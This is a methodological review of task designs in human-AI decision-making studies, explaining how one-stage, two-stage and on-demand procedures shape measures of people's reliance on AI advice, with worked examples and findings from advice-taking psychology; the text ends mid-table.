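# Task structures for human-AI decision studies: one-stage, two-stage and on-demand explanation designs

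## The three task structures and what happens in a trial

Studies of AI-assisted decision-making look at how people decide when a computer system suggests an answer but they make the final decision. A participant works through a series of cases, such as X-ray images, loan applications or online biographies, and the system proposes an answer, called a *recommendation*, for each one. It often adds an *explanation*, which is information meant to justify or clarify the recommendation, such as highlighted features of the case or a few sentences of reasons. Researchers run these studies to learn whether people follow good recommendations and reject bad ones, and whether explanations help them tell the two apart.

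The studies differ in when the AI's output appears. In a *one-stage design*, the participant sees the case and the output together and answers once. In a *two-stage design*, the participant records an answer, then sees the output and may revise. In an *on-demand design*, some or all of the output stays hidden until the participant asks for it.

One-stage designs are the most common overall. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a systematic review of 105 articles, divided their procedures into 131 sequences of interaction and found the one-stage pattern 67 times, the two-stage pattern 28 times and requests for assistance 25 times. Designs with two or more stages are more common in studies that measure whether people rely on AI *appropriately*, because the measures typically used need an answer from before the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees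 and Papangelis (2026) found a procedure with two or more stages in 20 of 22 such studies and a one-stage procedure in four (some used both).

### One student record, three trials

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine working in a university's student support office. The screen shows a table of one second-year student's grades, exams taken and passed in the first two semesters, family background, earlier studies, tuition payments and debt. The participant predicts whether the student will graduate or drop out. The AI's recommendation is a single word, "graduate" or "dropout". The explanation lists the three features of the record that best fit the prediction and colours them green or red in the table.

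In an invented example, a student passed most exams in the first semester, failed several in the second and owes tuition. The AI recommends "dropout" and highlights the failed exams, the debt and a low average grade. The student later graduated, so the recommendation is wrong, but the participant cannot know this.

In a **one-stage** trial, the participant sees the table, the AI's recommendation of "dropout" and the highlighting all at once. The participant answers "dropout", and the study records only that answer. The researchers know the true outcome, so they can mark the trial as agreement with a wrong recommendation, but they can't tell how the participant reached the answer. The study would record the same data for a participant who leaned towards "graduate" until the highlighted debt changed their mind, one who decided on "dropout" from the failed exams before looking at the AI's recommendation,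 and one who didn't read the table at all.

In a **two-stage** trial, the participant first sees the table alone and answers "graduate", which the study stores as the *initial answer*. The AI's prediction, "dropout", and the highlighting then appear, and the participant either keeps "graduate" or changes to "dropout" as the *final answer*. Researchers can therefore tell whether a participant who ends on "dropout" switched to it or chose it from the start. Some studies also collect other data. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants gave a confidence rating with each answer and, between the two answers, had to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted. That step checks that people have read the advice, though it probably also makes them read it more closely.

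**On-demand.** *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) used this design, which Spillner and colleagues did not run. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The procedure is easy to adapt to the student record. The table appears with a button labelled "See AI's suggestion", which brings up the recommendation and the explanation together. The study can record whether the participant pressed the button, as well as the final answer. If they never press it, their answer is unaided. But participants choose which cases to handle alone, so these answers are a poor guide to how they would have done unaided on the rest. If they do press it, their earlier opinion is not recorded, as in a one-stage trial, unless the researchers ask for it first.

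### Timing the recommendation and timing the explanation

In all three trials the recommendation and the explanation appear together. When to show each is a separate choice, and treating the two choices as one causes a good deal of confusion. A study could show the recommendation, "dropout", beside the table from the start and put only the explanation behind a button. A click would then show that a participant who already knew the recommendation wanted the explanation. With Buçinca and colleagues' single button, a click could mean that the participant wanted the recommendation, the explanation or both.

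The label "on-demand" covers requests for the AI's answer and requests for supporting information, and a request for the answer may be optional or required. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* reports 14 sequences in which participants requested the AI's answer and 13 in which they requested supporting information. The request for the answer was optional in only three of the 14. In the other 11, participants could not finish the task without asking, so their requests don't show who wanted advice.

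Some designs leave out the recommendation. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, tested a form of assistance for predicting diabetes in which the screen highlights the features that weighed most in the AI's prediction but never shows the prediction. On the student record, this would mean colouring the cells for debt and failed exams without showing a prediction.

Collecting three answers per trial most clearly separates the effect of the AI's recommendation from the effect of its explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 participants visual puzzles that required finding the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, again after seeing the AI's recommendation, and a third time after seeing its explanation, rating their confidence each time.

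| | Alone | After recommendation | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Mean confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The recommendation raised accuracy with little change in confidence, and the explanation raised only confidence. In an ordinary two-stage trial, which releases both together, accuracy and confidence would have risen together, and a reader could easily have credited the explanation with both gains.

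However, the explanation always came last, after participants had already committed to two answers. It might help more when read alongside the recommendation. The same team effectively tested this in a one-stage study of 100 new participants on similar puzzles, and again found no significant gain from adding explanations to the recommendation. With 20 people per group, this is weak evidence of no effect. The result also did not carry over to logic questions from the American law-school admission test, where participants in another one-stage study answered 72.5% correctly with the AI's written explanations, against 48.5% for those who got the recommendation alone.

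### Delays, disagreements and separate phases

Several variants try to keep the benefits of a first answer without all of its costs, or the other way round.

With a *forced delay*, the participant has to wait for the AI's output but need not answer in the meantime. Buçinca and colleagues showed the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion and explanation appeared, hoping that people would form a hypothesis while they waited. The delay gives participants time to think, but the researcher has no initial answer to analyse.

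A study can also show *advice only after disagreement*. The participant answers first, and if the AI agrees, the trial ends. If the AI predicts "dropout" for the student record, only participants who answered "graduate" see its advice, and the rest move on to the next student. The drawback is that participants who understand the rule know that any advice they see contradicts them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a related design in which the person and the AI decide independently and a tiebreaker settles disagreements. The person is then no longer solely responsible for telling accurate advice from inaccurate advice.

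A *separate unaided phase* puts more time between the first answers and the AI's advice. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 participants judge 16 cases alone, then judge them again in a new order with the AI's recommendation and explanation on screen. Participants often failed to recognise the repeated cases or could not recall their first answers. The researchers wanted this, since a forgotten answer has little influence on the second judgement. The design doubles the work and adds some noise, because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice, so some of the changes between phases may not be due to the AI.

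The simplest way to get unaided answers is to use an *unaided control group*, other people who answer the same cases with no AI output. Researchers can then measure average unaided performance, but they can't tell what any particular participant in the AI group would have answered without the AI.

Using a control group is an example of a *between-subjects* comparison, in which different people work under different conditions. In a *within-subjects* comparison, the same people work under each condition, so differences in ability cancel out, but learning and fatigue from one condition carry over into the next. Chen and colleagues compared two types of explanation within subjects and randomised which came first. Buçinca and colleagues mixed the approaches by giving each participant two of the nine conditions. A two-stage trial includes a within-subjects comparison between the initial and final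 answers. To test whether a two-stage design itself changes behaviour, researchers need a comparison with people who weren't asked for an initial answer, or at least with cases where participants weren't asked for one.

### Names for the same designs

Papers use different names for these structures. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), a study of veterinary radiologists, uses "one-step" and "two-step", while *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) contrasts "AI-first" with "human-first" workflows. The table matches these and other labels to the three structures.

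| Source | One-stage | Two-stage | On-demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | one-step | two-step | – |
| Raees and Papangelis | concurrent | sequential | – |
| *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* | AI-first | AI-follow | request-driven |
| *From Evidence to Decision* | AI-first | human-first | on demand |
| Li and colleagues | immediate assistance | delayed recommendation | – |
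| Buçinca and colleagues | explanation | update | on demand |
| *More Isn't Always Better* | – | Judge-Advisor System | – |

The term "judge-advisor system" differs from the others. It calls the person who decides the judge and the source of the recommendation the advisor, which can be a human or an AI.

### Reliance, overreliance and underreliance

*Reliance* is what people do with a recommendation, as opposed to the trust they report in a questionnaire. Many studies measure it by counting how often the final answer matches the recommendation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define it more strictly, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Under this definition, reliance has no meaning when the two answers match, which seems right, since nobody needs to rely on a recommendation they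 had already reached.

*Overreliance* means ending with the AI's answer when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting the AI's answer when it is right. Studies can still mean different things by "overreliance", because they measure it differently. Suppose a participant answers "dropout" unaided for the invented student, sees the AI's mistaken "dropout" and keeps that answer. This participant overrelied by the measure Buçinca and colleagues used, which was agreement with the AI when it was wrong, but not by a definition that requires the AI to have changed the person's answer. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies judged reliance by the final answer alone, and another ten used measures that set aside cases where the initial answer already matched the recommendation.

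### The cost of asking first

To claim that the AI changed someone's judgement, researchers need to know what that person thought beforehand. Li and colleagues include each person's independent judgement as a variable in their model of AI-assisted decisions, but they can observe it only when people give an initial answer before seeing the recommendation. In the other designs, they have to infer it. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists its own one-stage design as a limitation for much the same reason.

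Asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's records their instinctive choice, but it also forces them to make one. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) points out this problem. Someone who would have skimmed the student's record and waited for the AI now has to read it and take a position. Psychologists call this *reactivity*, meaning that measuring a behaviour changes it.

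Asking for an initial answer could affect reliance on the AI in at least two ways. The first is *anchoring*, the pull that a first number or answer exerts on later judgement. The likely anchor is the AI's recommendation in a one-stage trial and the participant's own initial answer in a two-stage trial. *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that anchoring on one's own answer can reduce engagement with the AI, and Fogliato and colleagues add that people find it hard to reverse a decision they have already put effort into. The second is *cognitive forcing*, a feature of the procedure meant to make people think before they accept a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve this purpose. Many researchers use the initial answer to measure reliance, but Buçinca and colleagues used the two-stage design as a cognitive forcing device to reduce overreliance.

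The distortion does not seem to run in a consistent direction, which makes it hard for researchers to allow for. Fogliato's radiologists agreed with the AI less often when they had to give a provisional answer first, whereas Spillner's participants accepted more wrong recommendations in the two-stage design.

A person who checks an AI's output is a safeguard only if they notice when it is wrong. When the AI wrongly predicts "dropout", a participant who gives the same final answer may have abandoned a correct judgement, or may have made the same mistake alone. A study must distinguish these cases to show whether the AI's output made people worse at catching its errors.

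## What can be calculated from each structure

How often the AI moved people to a wrong answer is usually simple to calculate, but the calculation requires the answers people gave before seeing the AI's advice, which some designs don't collect.

### Agreement, match and switch rates

Three rates do most of the work:

- agreement rate = cases where the final answer equals the recommendation ÷ all cases
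- match rate = cases where the initial answer equals the recommendation ÷ all cases
- switch rate = cases where the participant changes to the recommendation ÷ cases where the initial answer differed from it

A participant can end on the AI's answer by starting there or by switching to it. So if nobody abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, then

agreement = match + (1 − match) × switch

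In a yes/no task, the condition that people keep every answer the AI confirms is reasonable, because the only other option is one that both the participant and the AI have rejected. The condition can still fail if a participant makes a slip or reconsiders the case. The match rate then has to be multiplied by the share of confirmed answers that people keep.

A one-stage study yields only the agreement rate, and very different behaviour can produce the same rate. An agreement rate of 82% could come from a match rate of 82% with no switching, a match rate of 70% with a switch rate of 40%, or a match rate of 50% with a switch rate of 64%.

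### A hundred cases

Take an invented participant who judges 100 yes/no cases in a two-stage study.

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant right alone | 64 | 14 |
| Participant wrong alone | 16 | 6 |
| Switches to the AI's answer | 8 of the 16 | 4 of the 14 |
| Participant right at the end | 72 | 10 |

In a yes/no task, a participant and an AI that are both wrong must have given the same answer. The initial answer therefore matches the recommendation on the 64 cases where both are right and the 6 where both are wrong, or 70 in total. The participant switches on 12 of the other 30 cases, a switch rate of 40%. Final agreement is therefore 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.82, or 82%. Final accuracy is also 82%, compared with 78% for the participant alone and 80% for the AI.

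It is a coincidence that agreement and accuracy are both 82%. With the same agreement, accuracy would be 90% if all 12 switches had been to correct recommendations and 66% if all 12 had been to wrong ones. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often conflate how much people rely on AI with how good their decisions are, and this 24-point gap at a fixed agreement rate suggests the criticism is fair.

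Published switch rates can also differ in their denominators. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called deference strength, which divides the same switches by all recommendations given. The participant above would score 12% on this measure rather than 40%.

### Two definitions of overreliance

On the AI's 20 errors, the participant ends up agreeing with the AI 10 times. Spillner and colleagues measure overreliance by counting accepted wrong recommendations, which gives 50% here. But six of the ten were shared mistakes, which the participant had made before seeing any advice. The participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice in only the other four.

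Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count only those four. Like Guo and colleagues, they set aside every case in which the initial answer matches the recommendation. They think it matters ethically whether the AI talked someone into an error or the person could not have solved the case anyway. From the remaining cases they calculate two rates:

- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the participant switches to a right recommendation ÷ cases where the initial answer was wrong and the recommendation right
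- relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the participant keeps a right answer against a wrong recommendation ÷ cases where the initial answer was right and the recommendation wrong

In the example, RAIR is 8/16, or 50%, and RSR is 10/14, or 71%. Overreliance in this sense is 1 − RSR, or 29%, and underreliance is 1 − RAIR, or 50%.

| | Judged by the final answer | Judged on initial disagreements only |
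|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 10/20 = 50% | 4/14 = 29% |
| Underreliance | 8/80 = 10% | 8/16 = 50% |

The two definitions lead to opposite conclusions about this participant. Someone reading the first column would try to make them more sceptical of the AI, while someone reading the second would try to make them more receptive. Both columns are correct, but they have different uses. A hospital needs the first if it wants to know how many of the AI's errors get past its doctors, since a mistake shared by the doctor and the AI harms the patient as much as any other. It needs the second if it wants to know how the AI's advice affected the doctors' judgement.

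The vocabulary makes this harder to follow. Raees and Papangelis describe a third scheme, used in two of their 22 studies. In this scheme, a shared mistake is "detrimental reliance", a harmful switch is "detrimental over-reliance", and a switch to *correct* advice is "beneficial over-reliance". *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* describes its measure of accepting incorrect advice as requiring "observable adoption", but the measure counts any final answer that matches a wrong recommendation from ChatGPT. A student who already had that wrong answer would be counted, even though the study recorded initial answers and could have excluded such cases.

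### Good judgement or stubbornness

A high RSR does not necessarily show that a participant judged the advice well, because someone who never changes an answer scores 100%. In a yes/no task, RAIR is the switch rate when the AI is right, and 100% minus RSR is the switch rate when the AI is wrong. People who can tell good advice from bad should switch more often when the AI is right. The invented participant does, switching 50% of the time when the AI is right and 29% of the time when it is wrong.

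In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on exactly half of the reviews shown. Some saw only the AI's recommendation, and others also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted.

| | RAIR | RSR | Switch rate when the AI was wrong (100% − RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
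| With highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 30.5% |

Without explanations, participants switched almost equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, so they seem to have been reluctant to switch in general. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the RSR of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the two switching rates differed by about eight points. The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in RSR was not significant (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often. That may be right, but a borderline result and a non-significant one are weak evidence that the two changes differ.

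It is better to test directly whether explanations affect how often people follow right advice differently from how often they follow wrong advice, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did. It found no detectable difference, although adding written explanations raised its measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against taking this gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. If the AI is right in most of the cases where people disagree with it, anything that makes them follow it more will improve their score.

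Campagner and colleagues point out that rates like RAIR and RSR also have wider margins of error because they use only part of the data. Spillner and colleagues gave each participant 15 cases, and the AI was wrong on four. A participant who, working alone, got 70% of those four right would contribute about three cases to RSR, and RSR could not be calculated for a participant who got all four wrong.

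### The same data without initial answers

Suppose a one-stage study produced the same final answers, although in practice they might differ because asking for an initial answer can change behaviour. The researchers could report final accuracy of 82% and overall agreement with the AI of 82%, with agreement of 90% where the AI was right and 50% where it was wrong. They could not tell whether the participant would have done better or worse alone.

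An unaided control group provides much of the missing information. Researchers randomly assign many participants to answer either with the AI or alone. They can then compare the control group's answers with the AI's recommendations, which that group never saw.

| | Two-stage | One-stage | One-stage with unaided control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Accuracy alone | 78% | unknown | 78%, from other people |
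| Match rate | 70% | unknown | 70%, from other people |
| Agreement when the AI is wrong | 50% | 50% | 50%, against 30% by chance overlap |
| Switch rate | 40% | unknown | 40% on average, if nobody drops a confirmed answer |
| Who switched, and on which case | known | unknown | unknown |

Comparison with the control group shows that the AI raised accuracy by four points on average and raised agreement with its wrong answers from 30% to 50%. A one-stage study without a control group would give only the 50% figure. Under the assumption about confirmed answers, the group averages also give the switch rate, (0.82 − 0.70) ÷ 0.30 = 0.40. Repeating the calculation separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong gives average RAIR and RSR.

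Researchers can't use the control group to work out whether a person switched answers on a particular trial. An average switch rate of 29% on wrong advice might mean that everybody gives in occasionally, or that 29% of people give in every time while the rest never do, and these two cases call for different remedies. Researchers also can't check whether people switched mainly when they were unsure of their first answer, because they have neither a first answer nor a confidence rating for it.

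On-demand designs add a *request rate*, the share of cases in which the participant asks for help. If the button hides the recommendation, overall agreement has two parts:

agreement = request rate × agreement after a request + (1 − request rate) × match without a request

The last term is a true match rate, but only for the cases that participants chose to handle alone. If the study asks for an initial answer before offering the button, researchers can also calculate a switch rate for the cases where participants pressed it.

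### Weight of advice for numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Psychologists measure the movement with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of someone who estimates a flight distance at 400 km, receives advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km. The weight is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. It would be 0 if the person had kept the first estimate and 1 if they had adopted the advice. With yes/no answers coded as 0 and 1, every defined weight is either 0 or 1, so the average weight is the switch rate.

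The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial answer, because the denominator is zero. As *Belief Revision and Delusions* points out, a person who then keeps the same answer might be sticking with it or following the advice. Such cases made up 2.33% of answers in that study and 0.67% in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, and both studies excluded them. This removes little data, but the excluded cases aren't always random. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, the advice on ordinary trials was always the correct answer, so the 16 trials removed for this reason were the ones that participants had got right by themselves.

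Extreme values come from small denominators and from people who move the "wrong" way. If the initial estimate is 490, the advice 500 and the final answer 540, the weight is 5. Averaged with nine ordinary weights of 0.3, this single answer lifts the mean from 0.30 to 0.77. Researchers have several ways of dealing with it:

- *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* moved weights outside the range from 0 to 1 (2.67% of observations) to the nearer end, which would give a mean of 0.37 here.
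- *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* removed them, which would give 0.30.
- *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* removed only weights above 2 or below −1.

Some papers, including the last of these, take absolute values in both the numerator and the denominator. This hides movement away from the advice. A person who starts at 400, hears 500 and moves to 350 has a weight of −0.5 under the signed formula but +0.5 under the absolute one, the same as someone who moved halfway towards the advice. An absolute formula also can't produce a weight below −1, so it is unclear what that cut-off removed.

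*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports a typical mean weight of 0.3 in studies of advice and repeats a warning by the psychologists Soll and Larrick that such a mean may conceal a mixture of strategies. Everyone might move 30% of the way towards the advice, or 30% of people might adopt it and the rest ignore it. Advice can also have an effect when its weight is zero. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, advice close to the first estimate made people more confident in their final answers even when they didn't change their estimate.

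An alternative to the ratio is a regression that predicts the final estimate from the initial estimate and the advice. It has no denominator that could be zero, but it still requires independent estimates from some source.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

All the rates so far depend on how each decision turned out. Guo and colleagues object that this mixes up two problems: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and following it about the right amount but on the wrong cases. Outcome-based rates also count bad luck as error. Suppose the invented participant could not tell which of the 30 disagreements the AI had got right. The AI was right on 16 of them, so the sensible policy would be to follow it every time. That policy gives an RSR of zero, which looks like total overreliance.

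In their framework, Guo and colleagues assume that people can form their own prediction for each case and that they consult the AI's recommendation before deciding. They then treat the decision as a choice between the AI's recommendation and the person's own unaided judgement. In a yes/no task, the person's reliance level, as they define it, is the switch rate.

The person's score is then compared with the scores of an ideally rational decision-maker, who knows how likely each recommender is to be right given everything on the screen. There are three reference points:

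- The *baseline* is the better of always following the AI and always following the person.
- The *benchmark* is the score of the rational decision-maker who chooses case by case.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score the rational decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

The gap between the benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark is *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the person's actual score is *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from baseline to benchmark, so that each is a share of what the human and AI together could have gained.

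In the 100 cases, the baseline is the AI's score of 80. The most generous benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who could foresee which recommender was right in every disagreement, which is 64 + 16 + 14 = 94. The other six cases are lost because both recommenders give the same wrong answer. The rational decision-maker would follow the AI on 16 of the 30 disagreements, while the participant did so on only 12 and therefore relied on the AI too little. With 12 switches, all well chosen, the best possible score is 90. Reliance loss is therefore four of the 14 points between the baseline and the benchmark, or 29%. Discrimination loss, which comes from picking the wrong cases, is larger at eight points, or 57%.

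This result depends a lot on how foreseeable the outcomes were. Suppose the cases contain only enough information to sort the disagreements into two groups of 15, with the AI right on 11 in one group and five in the other. The benchmark then falls to 85 and the mis-reliant benchmark to 83.6, so the two losses are nearly equal, at 1.4 and 1.6 points. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate both an upper bound, which treats the outcomes as foreseeable, and a lower bound, which groups similar cases. They report that their conclusions about real studies held under both bounds.

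One of those studies, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the American law-school admission test. Explanations had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. This suggests that a general warning to trust the AI less would not have helped much. In another reanalysis, of Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker gained little from consulting the participants, and no explanation could have made the combination much better than the AI alone.

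In this framework, an explanation derived from the case and the recommendation gives no new information to a decision-maker who already uses both perfectly. Any benefit has to come from helping real people use the information they already have.

Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. The reliance level alone does leave it out, since it is only a rate, but discrimination loss accounts for it. A more serious limit is that discrimination loss does not show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves. The framework also cannot represent an answer that neither recommender gave, and it needs the person's unaided answer to each case, which an ordinary one-stage study does not collect.

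### Inferring the missing answers with a model

Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate what one-stage participants would have answered alone. Their 60 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "dog", "boat" and "chair". Each participant alternated between runs of 48 images with the AI's output on screen and runs of 16 without it. A given image appeared with the AI's output for some participants and without it for others.

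The model uses the unaided trials to estimate each participant's skill and each image's difficulty. From these estimates it calculates θ, the probability that a particular person would classify a particular image correctly alone, even if that person saw the image only with the AI's help. Test designers use the same method to predict how a student would do on a question the student has not attempted.

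The second step adds α, the probability of switching to the AI's answer after an initial disagreement. When the AI is right,

probability of agreeing with the AI = θ + (1 − θ) × α

This is the agreement formula again, applied to one person and one image, with θ as the match rate. If a participant would be right 60% of the time on images like this one without the AI, and agrees with the AI 80% of the time when it is correct, α is 0.5. When the AI is wrong, the match rate is the chance that the person would make the same mistake. The model sets this chance at (1 − θ) ÷ 15 because it spreads wrong answers evenly over the 15 wrong categories.

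In the model, α varies with the participant's confidence, the AI's displayed confidence and the AI's accuracy. Participants did not report their unaided confidence in the trials with AI, so the model infers it. According to the model, people switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate overall. A separate two-stage experiment with 75 people, where the researchers could observe switching directly, showed the same patterns, though some of the exact rates differed.

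That is decent support for the method, but it rests on several assumptions:

- People never abandon an answer that the AI confirms, and never respond to a disagreement by choosing a third answer.
- Their tendency to switch stays the same throughout, even though they learned the correct answer after every trial and could adjust.
- Wrong answers fall evenly across the categories. If a blurred cat looks like a dog to both the person and the AI, they will share that mistake far more often than the model expects, and it will count some shared mistakes as switches.
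- People judge the image as well with the AI's answer in view as they do without it.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend in a study of explanations. Highlighting might help someone notice a feature and work out the answer themselves, or a visible recommendation might stop them from looking closely. Either would change the person's own judgement, but the model would record only a change in their willingness to switch.

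The model's output for a single trial is also a probability. In the example with θ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, a quarter of the agreements with a correct AI come from switching, but the data don't show which ones. Boidot, who built on this work, argues that its account of reliance still needs refinement to explain unexpected results.

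## Advice experiments in psychology: how a first answer changes the use of advice

Psychologists used two-stage designs to study advice between people long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, Sniezek and Buckley (1995) varied whether the judge formed an answer before receiving advice. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits them with introducing the judge-advisor method. Many later researchers had every judge answer first, because they needed that answer to calculate the weight of advice. Their studies therefore can't show how giving a first answer affects people.

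### Egocentric discounting

People who give a first answer and then see advice usually move too little toward the advice. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again, with their first answer and another student's estimate, and answered a second time. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5.

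Whether 0.27 is too low depends on how good the adviser is. If the two people's errors are unrelated and neither errs systematically in one direction, the most accurate mixture of their estimates uses

best weight on advice = own error variance ÷ (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

where the error variance is the average squared error. Two equally accurate people should therefore meet in the middle, at 0.5, because their random errors partly cancel. An adviser whose errors are typically half as large deserves a weight of 0.8. *Egocentric discounting* means giving one's own estimate more weight than its accuracy warrants, and Yaniv's students did so with advice from their peers.

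The term comes from Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. In one of their experiments, participants answered general-knowledge questions with either a good or a poor adviser and could judge the adviser only from feedback on the answers. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives the mean weights as 0.26 for the poor adviser and 0.52 for the good one, so people do notice quality. But 0.52 can be too low for a good adviser, and Yaniv reports that participants discounted both kinds of advice. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, cautions that the correct weight is unclear in many advice experiments, but says researchers can work it out for this one.

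Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers gain a reputation quickly and lose a good one more easily than they earn it. If an AI makes an obvious mistake early in a study with feedback, participants may therefore give its advice less weight for many later trials.

Yaniv attributes discounting to people knowing the reasons behind their own answer but not the adviser's. His finding that more knowledgeable participants discounted advice more fits this explanation, since they have more reasons to draw on. If he is right, an AI's explanation should reduce discounting by supplying the missing reasons.

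### Hiding the question

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, studied how people use advice when they have no opinion of their own by asking students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. In the first of three studies, one group saw the name of each food, recorded an estimate, saw five estimates from other people and then gave a final answer. The other group was "blindfolded": they saw a letter in place of the food's name and six estimates from people who had known what the food was, so they had only the advice to use.

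The second study dropped the first answer, so participants who knew the food saw six estimates straight away and answered once. The third did the same with five estimates, and also told the blindfolded group the name of the food after they had answered and let them revise.

| Study | Condition | Participants | Mean error (calories) | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food named, first answer recorded | 34 | 76.2 | 56% |
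| 1 | Food hidden | 33 | 66.0 | 47% |
| 2 | Food named, no first answer | 45 | 76.0 | 56% |
| 2 | Food hidden | 44 | 66.1 | 48% |
| 3 | Food named, no first answer | 46 | 78.2 | 58% |
| 3 | Food hidden | 46 | 63.9 | 44% |
| 3 | Same people, after learning the food | 46 | 66.2 | 60% |

The blindfolded participants were more accurate every time, and less confident. In the first study, those who knew the food kept their first answer in 52.5% of cases. Their final error was 76.2 calories, about the same as from averaging two randomly chosen opinions (74.1), though they had six available. Averaging all six would have reduced the error to 55.2.

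Blindfolded participants weren't told the question, so this result doesn't show that asking for an initial answer is harmful. The closest comparison of two-stage and one-stage designs is between the "food named" groups in the first two studies, whose errors were almost identical (76.2 and 76.0). The groups came from separate samples, and equal accuracy could hide different ways of using the advice, but the comparison gives no sign that recording an answer did any harm. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) similarly found in another paper that people who took someone else's perspective weighted opinions more evenly. Results were consistent in a study that did not ask for first estimates, which suggests that people form opinions even when researchers don't ask for them.

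The advantage of hiding the case from participants also depends on having several advisers of roughly equal skill, whose errors cancel when participants average their advice. A participant who saw a single AI recommendation but not the case could do little except copy the recommendation.

### Advice before or after an estimate

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared giving advice before and after a first guess in five studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of them. In one, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph, with a small bonus for guesses within three years. Half received the advice before they saw the photograph. The others saw the photograph, guessed, received the advice and could then revise. Everyone believed the advice was one survey taker's answer, but it was the median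 guess of a separate group and therefore fairly good.

People who saw the advice first ended up close to it less often than people who guessed first. Rader and colleagues call this the *push-away effect*. People treat the advised number as a starting point and adjust away from it, so someone who hears "42" might settle on 39 or 45. The advice-first participants also had less confidence in the advice, were more likely to judge it unfavourably and searched more for additional cues. Participants who guessed first were more confident in advice that was near their guess and tended to follow it, but they tended to ignore advice that was far from their guess.

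Another experiment, with 1,232 people, included bad advice, such as telling participants that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. Here the bad advice did sway the advice-first group and reduced their accuracy. People who had guessed first were less influenced by it and more accurate overall, although both groups did better than people who had no advice.

Making a first guess brought people closer to good advice and kept them further from bad advice. Part of the effect for good advice may have little to do with using the advice, since a median is near where many people would guess anyway. The match rate has the same problem. It is harder to find such an explanation for the effect on bad advice.

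These results only partly support a common argument for two-stage designs. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested ways of improving reliance on a language model's advice, argues that one-stage studies can inflate overreliance because they give participants less reason to engage with the task. Rader and colleagues' results support this when the advice was bad, but when it was good, showing it first led to something closer to underreliance.

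### Why a first answer might matter

At least five mechanisms could be at work, and they make different predictions for AI studies.

| Mechanism | Prediction for a two-stage AI study |
|---|---|
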